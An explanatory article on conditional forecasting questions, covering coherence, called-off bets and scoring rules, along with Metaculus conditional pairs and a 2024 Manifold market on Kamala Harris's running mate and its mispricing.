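# Conditional questions and conditional forecasting trees on crowd platforms

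## What a conditional forecast says and when it is coherent

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if the central bank raises interest rates. Forecasters answer with a probability, which is scored only if the condition comes true. Online forecasting platforms pose such questions to large crowds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has joined conditional questions into trees to find which nearer-term events would most change a forecast of human extinction caused by AI.

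Metaculus, a platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, asks users for probabilities directly. Users set a slider to the probability they believe, can revise it until the question closes, and receive a score once the outcome is known. The site publishes a "community prediction", which is the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus says that this resembles a prediction market but is not one, because nobody buys or sells anything.

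Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in mana, a play-money currency that Manifold does not convert to cash. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 0.75 mana implies a 75% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher expects to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up.

Conditional questions are appealing largely because they directly address what a policy would lead to. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, finds them more exciting than ordinary questions for this reason. He also notes that prediction markets have been slow to try them, partly because refunding everybody when the condition fails is a nuisance.

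### Conditional probability

Write c for the condition and U for the outcome. P(U|c), read "the probability of U given c", is the degree of belief in U on the assumption that c is true "and nothing more", in the words of Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*. When c has some chance of happening, the definition in terms of ordinary probabilities is

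P(U|c) = P(c and U) / P(c).

Suppose c is a dockworkers' strike at some port this autumn and U is the port missing its cargo target for the year. A forecaster puts the chance of a strike at 20%. She thinks the port has a 30% chance of missing its target if there is a strike and a 5% chance if there is none. Her beliefs, spread over 100 equally likely ways the year could go, look like this:

| | Misses target (U) | Meets target | Total |
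|---|---|---|---|
| Strike (c) | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No strike | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The overall chance of a missed target is therefore 10%. The general rule behind the bottom row is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not c)P(U|not c) = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Other numbers in the table are easy to confuse with the 30%. The chance of both a strike and a missed target is only 6%. The chance that a strike took place, given that the port missed its target, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. In textbook logic, "if c then U" is true whenever c is false, so it is false only in the 14 cases where there was a strike and the port met its target, which gives it a probability of 86%. The platforms ask forecasters for the 30%.

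P(U|c) also does not measure the effect of bringing c about. In Alexander's example, a Democratic win in 2026 might raise the probability of a bad economy in 2027 only because the economy was already bad and helped the Democrats win. Similarly, falling trade could both provoke the strike and reduce the port's cargo, and then averting the strike would do little to help meet the target.

### When the numbers fit together

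A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the rules of probability. The port forecaster's numbers could all be badly wrong and still be coherent. But in an incoherent set at least one number must be wrong, and anyone can check for incoherence without waiting for events.

By the law of total probability, P(U) is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them, at a point that depends on P(c). News of a strike would raise the port forecaster's 10% by 20 points, and news of no strike would lower it by 5. The two changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.20 × 20 = 0.80 × 5. If she changed P(U) to 15% and kept the 30% and the 5%, her forecasts would imply a 40% chance of a strike. If she still put that chance at 20%, the four numbers would be inconsistent, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

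P(U) and P(c) also put a ceiling on P(U|c) without any help from the other branch. The cases in which c and U both happen are among the cases in which U happens, so P(c and U) cannot exceed P(U). Dividing by P(c) gives

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c).

For the port, the ceiling is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, and a forecaster who gives that answer believes that the port will never miss its target without a strike. Suppose someone accepts 20% for the strike and 10% for the missed target but answers 80% to the conditional question. Those numbers imply a 16% chance of a strike with a missed target, which is higher than the 10% chance of a missed target of any kind. For the total chance of a missed target to be 10%, P(U|not c) would have to be −7.5%.

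The ceiling is much less useful for rare conditions, where almost any answer will pass a coherence check. If the chance of a strike is 2% and P(U) remains 10%, the formula gives a ceiling of 500%, which rules out nothing. P(U|c) can be anything from 0 to 100%, and P(U|not c) only has to fall from 10.2% to 8.2% to compensate.

A crowd can be incoherent even when each of its members is coherent. For example, three forecasters who all think U is impossible without c might put P(c) at 10%, 50% and 90%, and P(U|c) at 90%, 50% and 10% respectively, so their values of P(U) are 9%, 25% and 9%. The medians are 50% for c, 50% for U given c, and 9% for U. But if P(c) is 50% and P(U) is 9%, P(U|c) can be at most 18%. Metaculus takes the median of each question separately and does not require even mutually exclusive outcomes on one page to sum to 100%. So an incoherent set of community predictions is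 weak evidence that any particular forecaster was confused.

### The called-off bet

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician whose theory treats probability as a person's degree of belief, tied conditional probability to a bet that someone calls off if the condition fails. Gilio and Sanfilippo set out the version in which the bettor pays in advance. For a share at price m the terms are:

| What happens | Share returns | Profit |
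|---|---|---|
| c and U | 1 | 1 − m |
| c without U | 0 | −m |
| c fails | m | 0 |

The last row contributes nothing to the expected profit. The other two give

P(c) × [P(U|c)(1 − m) − (1 − P(U|c))m] = P(c)(P(U|c) − m).

The expected profit is zero when m equals P(U|c), whatever P(c) is. A trader who thinks U has a 30% chance given c should buy below 0.30 and sell above it. This is the argument for reading the price of such a share as a conditional probability.

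Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that two ordinary securities together make the same bet. One pays 1 if c and U both happen, and the other pays m if c does not happen. With the port's numbers, the pair should cost 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.30.

A trader's expected profit depends on P(c), even though the break-even price does not. Suppose the price is 0.20 and a trader has good reason to think 0.30 is correct. On an ordinary market, 1,000 mana buys 5,000 shares if the purchase does not move the price, and an expected profit of 0.10 a share comes to 500 mana. On a conditional market, the expected profit is 400 mana if the condition has an 80% chance of holding, but only 10 mana if it has a 2% chance. In the 2% case, the trader gets the stake back 98 times in 100, having been unable to use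 it in the meantime. Manifold warns that cancelling a market imposes an opportunity cost on bettors. The trader has to do the same research in each case, so prices on markets with unlikely conditions can stay wrong because nobody has enough reason to correct them.

The called-off bet also shows what incoherence can cost. Take the person who said 20% for c, 10% for U and 80% for U given c, and who will trade at those prices. An opponent sells this person 100 called-off shares at 0.80 and 80 shares in c at 0.20, and buys 100 shares in U from them at 0.10. The incoherent person's profits, in mana, are:

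| What happens | 100 called-off shares | 100 shares in U, sold | 80 shares in c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and U | +20 | −90 | +64 | −6 |
| c without U | −80 | +10 | +64 | −6 |
| U without c | 0 | −90 | −16 | −106 |
| Neither | 0 | +10 | −16 | −6 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that betting odds which violate the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book, and a converse that odds which obey the axioms never do, provided the bets are suitably restricted. It also gives the objections that the loss is only potential, because a person can decline to bet or may never meet a clever opponent, and that reversing the bets would give the incoherent person a sure gain.

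The objections are weaker for markets, since traders do look for such gaps. But the opponent in the example must put up 94 mana for a certain gain of 6, and must wait for the questions to resolve. If that takes several years, a patient trader may well find a better use for the mana. Separate markets on c, on U and on U given c are therefore coherent only to the extent that somebody finds it worthwhile to make them so.

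A combinatorial market avoids the problem by design. In the system that Sun and colleagues describe, one automated market maker holds a single consistent probability distribution over all combinations of events, and each trade edits that distribution. A trader can raise P(U|c) without changing P(c) or P(U|not c), and P(U) updates automatically. Earlier implementations listed every combination, which limited a market to about 20 related yes-or-no events. Sun and colleagues' system can handle more because it uses a Bayesian network, which stores only the direct dependencies between events.

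### Scoring a branch that never happened

Forecasters on Metaculus earn scores instead of placing bets, so no one can run a Dutch book against them. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason to be honest, because a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting exactly what she believes. A scoring rule can easily lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% averages 0.72 under that rule and a dishonest 5% averages 0.80. The logarithmic score, which underlies all of Metaculus's scores, is the natural logarithm of that same probability. It averages −0.45 for the honest forecast and −0.54 for the 5% forecast, so the honest forecast scores higher.

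When the condition of a conditional question fails, Metaculus annuls the question and leaves it unscored. That might seem to let forecasters off, but it does not weaken the incentive to be truthful. Let S(q) be the score for reporting q on the branch that counts. The expected score is

P(c) × E[S(q) | c] + P(not c) × 0.

The report q appears only in the first term, which is the expected score given c multiplied by the positive constant P(c). The best q therefore maximises that expected score, and under a strictly proper rule only P(U|c) does so. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) call this result trivial in *Dominating countably many forecasts*. But it depends on how the platform treats the failed branch. If Metaculus resolved the port question as No whenever there was no strike, the best answer would fall from 30% to 6%, the chance that there is a strike and the target is missed.

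The stakes shrink as P(c) falls, as they do in a market. In one of Metaculus's examples, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects 28 points for forecasting 80% and 21 for forecasting 90%. If the question depends on a condition with a 2% chance, the advantage of honesty falls from 7 points to 0.14. An honest forecast still has the highest expected score, but hardly anyone would notice the penalty for a careless guess.

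Incoherence is also harmful where nobody bets but forecasts are scored with a proper rule. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under a broad class of proper rules, any incoherent set of forecasts has a rival set that scores better whatever happens. Gilio and Sanfilippo describe the equivalent result for conditional forecasts, which incur no penalty if the condition fails. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), answers of 17.5%, 13.5% and 76.5% earn a lower total penalty in all four cases than the earlier incoherent answers of 20%, 10% and 80%. The margin can be tiny, as when neither event happens and the penalty falls from 0.0500 to 0.0489.

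All of this assumes that the forecast does not influence the condition. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) studies the case where it does, because a decision maker reads the forecasts before choosing an action. Only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored against an outcome, so an expert may gain by steering the choice. For example, suppose a firm will adopt whichever of two plans has the higher forecast of success, and an expert privately gives plan A a 60% chance and plan B a 10% chance. On the scale Metaculus uses, where a forecast of 50% earns 0, an honest forecast has an expected score of about 3 points if the firm adopts A and about 53 if it adopts B, because B's failure is much easier to predict. The expert therefore does best by reporting 5% for A and an honest 10% for B. The firm then adopts B, the worse plan, and the false forecast for A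 is never scored.

A forecaster on a public platform can rarely decide an election or a strike in this way, so the assumption is usually safe there. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that when a decision maker uses forecasts to choose an action, no proper scoring rule can make honest forecasts about the rejected actions strictly optimal. Some rules do align the forecaster's incentives with the decision maker's and remain strictly proper for the action taken.

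## Metaculus conditional pairs

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. A pair shows P(U|c) and P(U|not c) side by side, so the gap between them shows how much the crowd thinks the condition matters. Metaculus (2023) called pairs a step towards helping people "quantify and understand the impact of particular events and policy decisions".

The launch announcement also gave a more modest reason, which is that two forecasters can agree about P(c) and P(U) and still disagree about how the events are related. Suppose both give c a 20% chance and U a 45% chance. One thinks c is irrelevant and would answer 45% whether or not it happens. The other would answer 65% if c happens and 40% if it does not, which also gives U a 45% chance overall. They would earn identical scores on two ordinary questions, but a conditional pair shows the disagreement, and one of them eventually scores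 better than the other.

### How users build a pair

To create a conditional pair, a user picks an existing yes-or-no question as the parent, which sets the condition, and another as the child, which gives the event to forecast. Moderators review the pair before it enters the question feed. The Metaculus employee christian (2023) announced the feature on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 February in *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*. A colleague told a reader there that only administrators could create pairs for the time being, but Metaculus later let all users create them.

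In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. If Bing had a 10% chance of reaching 5%, for example, these forecasts would imply an overall chance of 45.2%.

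The announcement gave the condition as "at least 5%" in one place and "more than 5%" in another. A pair resolves according to its parent and child questions, so forecasters should read the criteria of both rather than rely on the short titles in the pair.

Metaculus advises users to look for an interesting relationship between two outcomes. One may cause the other, or a third factor may drive both. Its suggestions included whether TikTok's US business would be sold before 2024 if the US did not ban the app by then, and whether Russia would control any formerly Ukrainian territory if Ukraine cut the land bridge to Crimea.

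This advice makes for good forecasting questions, but it is less suited to measuring the impact of decisions, because a conditional probability does not measure a causal effect. For instance, a new search technology could have both raised Bing's share and hurt Alphabet. The 12-point gap would then have been useful to an investor watching Bing's share for news about Alphabet, but a poor guide for someone deciding whether to help Bing grow.

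### Later extensions

Metaculus added histograms to conditional pairs on 31 March 2023. They show the spread of individual forecasts on each branch, which the median does not. A median of 50% can come from a crowd that agrees on 50%, or from one split between people near 10% and people near 90%.

Users can now also choose a parent or child from a question group, a page that collects related questions. The group on who would win the 2024 US presidential election had a subquestion for Donald Trump, which was the parent in several pairs.

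*Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (christian, 2023) announced in May 2023 that the answer to the child question could be a number or a date, though the parent still had to be a yes-or-no question. One example was a forecast of when humans would reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket reached orbit that year. Forecasters enter a full probability distribution for each branch.

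These questions need a different coherence check because median dates do not average the way probabilities do. Suppose Starship has a 50% chance of reaching orbit. If it does, a forecaster expects a Mars landing in 2040 with 60% probability and in 2060 with 40%. If it does not, she is certain the landing will be in 2060. Her conditional medians are 2040 and 2060, which average to 2050, but her overall median is 2060 because 2040 has only a 30% chance. The check works for the probability of a landing before a fixed date. Her probability of a landing before 2050 is 60% if Starship reaches orbit, 0% if it does not, and 30% overall, as the law of total probability requires.

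Conditional pairs were still in use in 2026. Metaculus's FAQ had an entry on them in March, according to the contents list reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*, and in June existing pairs still had the same two branches and labels. It is less clear whether users can still create pairs with continuous children. In October 2025 the FAQ required both parent and child to be binary, so Metaculus had either narrowed the feature or not updated that passage. Hickman (2026) describes a newer way of relating questions, called question links, in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*.

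### How a pair resolves

Metaculus explains resolution with the weather. The parent is whether it rains today, and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. There are four possible results:

| Today | Tomorrow | "If yes" branch | "If no" branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Yes | Annulled |
| Rain | Dry | No | Annulled |
| Dry | Rain | Annulled | Yes |
| Dry | Dry | Annulled | No |

In the FAQ's example, it rains today, so the parent resolves Yes and the "if no" branch immediately becomes Annulled. The "if yes" branch remains unresolved until the child resolves. Tomorrow is dry, so the child and the "if yes" branch both resolve No, and Metaculus scores the branch like any other binary question.

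Metaculus labels a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It labels a branch Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's assumption turned out false. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus introduced the Annulled label in April 2023, two months after the first pairs. Until then, Ambiguous was its only label for a question it could not otherwise resolve.

Forecasting on the surviving branch closes before the child question resolves. In one pair, the parent was whether Trump would win the 2024 election, and the child was whether the US would respond with military force if China invaded Taiwan before 2035. Metaculus closed both branches on 7 November 2024, once the parent had closed, and scheduled their resolution for January 2035. Closing them makes sense, since the surviving branch now duplicates the ordinary child question. But forecasters on that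 pair may wait ten years for a score, and the branch's forecast will stay as it was in November 2024 however much opinion changes.

In the rain example, the parent resolves first, as it usually does, but the child can easily resolve first instead. Alphabet's value could have dropped below $1 trillion in 2023, months before anyone knew Bing's share for March 2024. Under the general rule, a pair's branches resolve automatically when the parent and child resolve, so this pair would have stayed open until the parent's resolution determined which branch counted. Any forecasts made in the meantime would be worthless as conditional forecasts, because a forecaster who already knows that U has happened should answer 100% on both branches.

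If the parent is ambiguous and nobody can tell whether c happened, there is no basis for choosing a branch to score. Leaving both branches unscored would be consistent with how Metaculus treats ambiguous questions generally, but the rain example does not cover this case either.

### Scores and the Conditional Cup

Metaculus computes two main scores for the branch that counts. One of them, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with 50%. In one case from the launch announcement, Bing fails to reach 5% and Alphabet's value falls below $1 trillion. The "if no" branch then resolves Yes, and the 56% forecast on the "if yes" branch is not scored. On the "if no" branch, a forecaster who had kept to the community's 44% would score −18, and one who had said 60% would score +26.

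A forecaster's Peer score is the average difference between her logarithmic score and each other forecaster's, multiplied by 100. If three people forecast 90%, 50% and 90% on a branch that resolves Yes, their Peer scores are +29, −59 and +29. Before rounding, the Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. Both kinds of score are averages over the time the question was open, and a forecaster earns 0 for any period before her first forecast.

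Metaculus ran a tournament of conditional pairs from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. In *Conditional Cup* (2023), it promised one new pair a week, about 60 in total, and said participants would forecast both branches of each. It also said it would recognise its "first champion of conditional forecasting" at the end.

Metaculus changed its tournament scoring in March 2024, about five months after the Cup began. Under the old method, a forecaster's rank depended on how her forecasts compared with the median of other participants' forecasts, and on how much of each question's lifetime she covered. The new method adds up Peer scores and gives 0 for any question a participant skipped. Metaculus kept the old method for some tournaments already under way, and it is not clear which method applied to the Cup.

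There seems to be no published winner, participation figure or analysis of the results. The Cup would have been the most natural source of evidence on how accurate pairs are, though the sample would have been small. Sixty pairs contain 120 branches, but at most 60 can be scored, and fewer would have been scored by the end of 2024 if some child questions had later deadlines. If the 60 scored forecasts were all 70% and perfectly calibrated, chance alone would typically move the share that came true about 6 percentage points away from 70%.

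### Why the published numbers may not fit together

A pair involves four community predictions, one each for the parent, the child and the two branches. Users forecast each separately, so the four medians can be incoherent in the way described earlier, even when every forecaster is coherent.

In the following example, three people make all their forecasts at the same time, so recency has no effect. The last column follows from the other three by the law of total probability.

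| | P(c) | P(U given c) | P(U given not c) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Carla | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Median | 50% | 90% | 10% | 30% |

The median of the child question is 30%. But the other three medians imply

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50.

So the site would show 30% for U on one page and numbers that imply 50% on two others. The published 90% for U given c is also above its ceiling of 60% (0.30 / 0.50). The median of P(c) comes from Ben, the 90% comes from Ana and Carla, and no single forecaster holds the combination of views in the bottom row.

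Replacing medians with simple averages would reduce the gap here without closing it. The averages are 50% for c, 77% for U given c and 23% for U given not c, which together imply 50% for U, but the average forecast for U is 45%. The gap remains because a simple average gives Carla's 50% on the "if not c" branch as much weight as Ana's 10%, although Carla thinks that branch has only a 10% chance of occurring and Ana thinks it has a 90% chance.

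Averaging the chances of whole outcomes removes the inconsistency. The three forecasters give "c and U" chances of 9%, 25% and 81%, an average of 38.3%. They give "U without c" chances of 9%, 5% and 5%, an average of 6.3%. Adding the two averages gives 45% for U, and dividing each one by the average chance of its condition gives 77% for U given c and 13% for U given not c. In effect, the method weights each person's conditional forecast by the probability they gave to the condition.

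Metaculus would have difficulty adopting this method because it requires the same people to forecast the parent and both branches, and someone who answers one question need not answer the others. The method also loses the main advantage of a median, that a few extreme forecasts cannot move it far; here, Carla's forecasts alone account for most of the difference between 30% and 45%.

Another remedy is to replace the incoherent numbers with the nearest coherent set. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* develops this approach for panels of human judges, whom it calls "notoriously incoherent", and who may each have assessed different events. By squared distance, the coherent set nearest to the medians in the table is roughly 42% for c, 86% for U given c, 5% for U given not c and 39% for U. This method adjusts all four numbers, which is reasonable if nothing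 is known about which of them is wrong. The 39% is closer than the published 30% to the average of the three people's beliefs about U, but it is not necessarily closer to the truth.

On Metaculus itself, the probabilities can also be inconsistent because different people forecast the parent, the child and the pair at different times. When important news arrives, forecasts on the busier pages change first, and the probabilities can disagree until enough people revisit the other pages. A forecaster who notices the disagreement can use it to identify forecasts that may be out of date.

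### What real pairs show

Fully checking a real pair requires all four numbers from the same date. No published study seems to have done this. christian reports that Metaculus's data interface provides aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions, so a systematic check should not be difficult.

Three of the four numbers are available for a pair that the user will_aldred (2024) created. The parent question is whether the US will officially threaten before 2030 to use nuclear weapons in defence of Taiwan, and the child question is whether the US and China will go to war before 2035. In November 2025 the 22 forecasters on the pair gave war a median probability of 5% if the threat occurs and 4.9% if it does not. In January 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. make an official statement before 2030 threatening nuclear use* was 5%, from 31 forecasters. Together these imply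 a 4.9% chance of war. The ten-month gap does not affect the check, because any value of P(c) would imply a chance between 4.9% and 5%.

The child's own forecast would therefore have to be about 5% for the set to be coherent. The larger problem is that the 5% on the "if yes" branch is hard to believe. An American president would be most likely to make such a threat in a severe crisis or during a war that had already begun. Suppose there is a 2% chance of war before 2030, and one in four such wars would bring an official nuclear threat. Those cases alone have a probability of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% chance of a threat, so the "if yes" forecast would have to be at least 10%, before counting any threat that came first and led to war. The published numbers instead imply only a 0.25% chance of both a threat and a war.

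A likely explanation is that forecasters had little reason to think hard about the "if yes" branch, since the crowd's estimate implies a 95% chance that Metaculus will annul it. The "if no" branch is much more likely to be scored, but it adds almost nothing to the ordinary child question, because a condition with a 95% chance of holding barely changes the forecast. So when the parent is unlikely, nearly all the new information in a pair has to come from the branch that is less likely to be scored.

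The same user paired the nuclear threat with a question on whether China will have 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030. The pair drew 17 forecasters, with medians of 60% if the threat occurs and 58% if it does not (will_aldred, 2024). A small gap is easier to defend here, because China's arsenal by 2030 depends heavily on plans it has already made. But we cannot tell from the medians alone whether forecasters considered the parent and decided it hardly matters, or paid it little attention.

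Pairs with a closely contested parent avoid this weakness, since each branch has a good chance of being scored. One pair asked whether China would invade Taiwan, depending on whether Trump won in 2024. Its 44 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 26% if he won and 20% if he did not. Trump won, so the second branch was annulled. The 26% forecast will eventually be scored, but no outcome can show whether the 6-point gap was right, because nobody will observe what would have happened if Trump had lost.

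Results from many pairs could at least show whether the scored branches are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 26% chance happen about 26% of the time. No study seems to have tested this for conditional pairs. Because a branch is scored only if its condition comes true, the sample would contain many forecasts on likely conditions and few on unlikely ones, such as the nuclear threat.

The record on ordinary Metaculus questions is better documented. For questions that resolved in 2021, before pairs existed, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the community prediction, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes the community's calibration over the past five years as strong because about half of the observed frequencies fall within a 90% interval around perfect calibration.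 This result is weaker than it sounds, since about nine in ten should fall inside the interval if the crowd is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent. The departures may still be small in absolute terms, because the interval narrows as the number of questions grows.

Even an excellent record on ordinary questions would only partly apply to conditional pairs. That paper included only questions with at least 100 forecasts, to make the community prediction reliable. The three pairs described above had 44, 22 and 17 forecasters. These counts are not directly comparable with the paper's threshold, because some people will have forecast more than once, but the crowds are small. On one side of each nuclear pair, forecasters were also answering a question that will probably never be scored.

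## Manifold's refunded bets and the 2024 running-mate market

Manifold has no special format for conditional questions, so users create an ordinary market and write the condition into its resolution criteria. The market resolves Yes if c and U both happen, No if c happens without U, and N/A if c does not happen. To compare several conditions, a user can create a multiple-choice market whose answers have independent prices. Each answer then works as a separate conditional market.

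### What a refund returns

An N/A resolution cancels the bets. Traders get back the mana they staked, and those who funded the market's liquidity get back what they put in, including the initial cost of creating the market. Manifold also takes back the profits of traders who sold their shares early. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares for 50 mana, sells them for 75 when the price rises, and bets the proceeds elsewhere. If the condition then fails, Manifold deducts 25 mana from her balance, which can go below zero. The user dreev writes in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that this "invariably surprises people".

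In 2024 Manifold did not refund its share of the trading fees when a market resolved N/A, according to a trader's account in *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Manifold's current FAQ does not mention trading fees.

Traders also cannot use their mana in the meantime, though loans partly make up for this. Under the current rules, users can claim free loans worth 1% to 3% of their positions each day. Paying members can also borrow on demand at 0.03% a day, or 2.7% over 90 days. Markets with ten or fewer traders do not qualify.

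An older version of Manifold's FAQ listed conditional markets as a valid reason for a creator to resolve a market N/A. By April 2026, only moderators and staff could do so, and Manifold told users in its FAQ not to create markets that relied on N/A resolution. Taken literally, this rules out the standard conditional market unless a moderator agrees to help.

The FAQ gives no reason for the change, but dreev describes an abuse that the change makes harder. In dreev's example, the creator of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas bets everything on Yes. When no aliens arrive, the creator cites an ambiguity in the word "aliens", cancels the market and gets the stake back. dreev makes an exception for markets whose criteria specify in advance when they will resolve N/A, as conditional markets do.

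### The market on Harris's running mate

In the summer of 2024, Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic presidential candidate and had to choose a running mate. A Manifold user created a market on whether she would win, with a separate answer for each possible running mate. It became popular because it seemed to show who would help her most. The columnist Matthew Yglesias cited it when arguing that Harris should do more to court Republicans opposed to Donald Trump.

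The trader who wrote the LessWrong post was irritated by this popularity and began trading in the market. Somebody had pushed the answer for Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, down to 38%. The trader spent 140 mana, which cost between 14 and 20 US cents, to raise it to 44%, Harris's overall chance of winning. The trader expected Harris to choose someone else, in which case all but about 3 mana would be refunded.

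Manifold's politics newsletter then devoted four paragraphs to Whitmer, citing the market as evidence that she was a viable candidate. The trader's 140 mana was still holding up the price when the newsletter came out, and without it Whitmer would have been back below 40%.

The trader chose 44% because it was the figure for a running mate who makes no difference to the result, so it contained no information about Whitmer in particular. The earlier 38% may have been somebody's considered judgement or a whim, and nobody could tell which from the price.

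On 5 August, traders on the real-money prediction market Polymarket gave Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro a 68% chance of being chosen, according to CoinDesk's *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024). The next day, Minnesota governor Tim Walz gave his first speech as Harris's running mate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Harris lost in November, so under the Manifold market's rules the Walz answer resolves No and all the others resolve N/A, which means the prices for Whitmer and Shapiro were never tested against an outcome.

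### Why nobody corrects the price

The expected profit from a called-off bet shrinks in proportion to P(c), as shown earlier, but the fee does not. The Whitmer trade shows how much this matters. About 3 of the 140 mana went on fees. If the other 137 bought Yes shares at an average price of 0.41, they bought about 334 shares. Suppose 44% was exactly right. The shares would then be worth 147 mana on average if Harris chose Whitmer, a profit of 7. If Harris chose anyone else, the trader would lose 3. The expected profit is

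P(c) × 7 − P(not c) × 3,

which is positive only if P(c) is above 30%. If Whitmer had a 2% chance, the trader could expect to lose 2.8 mana by correcting a six-point error. The trader knew this, and put the trade down to "epistemic cooperativeness as well as annoyance".

The same reasoning gives the range of prices that nobody has a financial reason to correct. The table shows this range, assuming that the true value of P(U|c) is 44% and that fees are 2% of each stake. The last column is for a trader who could earn 3% by using the mana elsewhere.

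| Chance of the condition | Uncorrected prices, fees only | Uncorrected prices, fees and 3% return elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% to 46% | 40% to 49% |
| 25% | 41% to 48% | 37% to 53% |
| 10% | 37% to 53% | 29% to 63% |
| 2% | 22% to 72% | 12% to 84% |

Traders gain nothing by correcting the price of a candidate who has no chance of being picked, because every bet on that candidate is refunded. One reader of the post gave the example of Batman, whose price could be anything.

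A person who wants publicity for a candidate faces the same small loss but gets publicity in return, and other traders have to pay a fee to undo the change. The post called most of the market's answers "pure popularity contests" for this reason. The market's creator replied that a popularity contest in which voting costs something is better than the usual kind. That may be true, but a few cents is very little to pay for a vote that newspaper columnists might quote.

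Checking whether the prices are coherent does not help much either. If Whitmer had a 2% chance of being chosen, moving her answer from 38% to 44% would change Harris's implied overall chance by only 0.12 points, so one can hardly tell from the other prices that hers is wrong.

Adding liquidity makes manipulation more expensive without making it profitable to correct the price. With ten times as much liquidity, moving Whitmer from 38% to 44% would take 1,400 mana and cost 30 in fees. The possible profit would also be ten times larger, so the trade would still break even if the condition had a 30% chance of being met.

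### When conditional prices are worth reading

The post concluded that people should almost never take conditional markets seriously. The newsletter's author largely agreed with the criticism, saying that citing the price had been sloppy and that the newsletter's disclaimer had been too weak. But the author thought conditional markets could still be useful, especially when the condition has more than a 25% chance of being met and the gap between correlation and causation is not too large.

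The 25% threshold is reasonable for detecting large differences. At that level in the table, fees alone make errors of up to about 4 points unprofitable to correct, and this rises to about 9 points if traders have a better use for their mana. But the differences between running mates are probably small. The post cites election forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of why choosing Shapiro over Walz could not plausibly change Harris's chances by 13 points. If the true difference was 2 or 3 points, a 25% chance of the condition being met would not be enough to make the market's comparison reliable.

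Another reader objected that many conditional markets have a condition with about a 50% chance, as in a market on whether border crossings will exceed some number if a particular party wins the presidency. Such a market may be off by a couple of points and still be informative if it shows a difference larger than that. The reader added that Shapiro's price had been a reasonable 46% for most of the running-mate market's existence. The objection seems right, and it makes "almost never" too strong, since the serious errors are mostly in the long shots.

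A market's creator can avoid unlikely conditions by combining them into one answer. Manifold's *If X is Harris' VP pick in the 2024 election*, which asked whether Harris would win Pennsylvania, had one answer for Shapiro and another for everyone else. Both conditions were reasonably likely according to Polymarket's figures. Manifold traders put Harris's chance of winning the state at 75% with Shapiro and 56% with anyone else. But the market had only nine traders, and according to its description, political scientists disagree about whether running mates bring any home-state advantage. A likely condition gives people a reason to correct a 19-point gap, but the gap remains unless someone trades on it.

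Play money may not be to blame for the mispricing. Real stakes attract people who look for mispriced bets, but they also give those people a stronger reason to avoid a market that will probably refund them and keep the fee. One reader of the post recalled looking at Betfair, a real-money betting exchange, during the 2016 US election. Among candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination, the implied chance of winning the presidency if nominated ranged from 0 to 100%, even though the markets were heavily traded. The reader's recollection is not backed by published figures, but it is what one would expect if nobody can make much money by correcting such prices.

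Readers also disagreed about whether Metaculus avoids the problem because forecasting there is free. One argued that it does not, because forecasting still takes time, an unlikely condition weakens the reward for accuracy, and someone who wants to be able to say that "Metaculus thinks X" still has a reason to distort the forecast. Another replied that a forecast can take about a minute and that people on Metaculus usually give their honest opinion even when scoring is remote. In that reader's experience, serious problems of this kind occurred only on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters, and only on a small minority of those.

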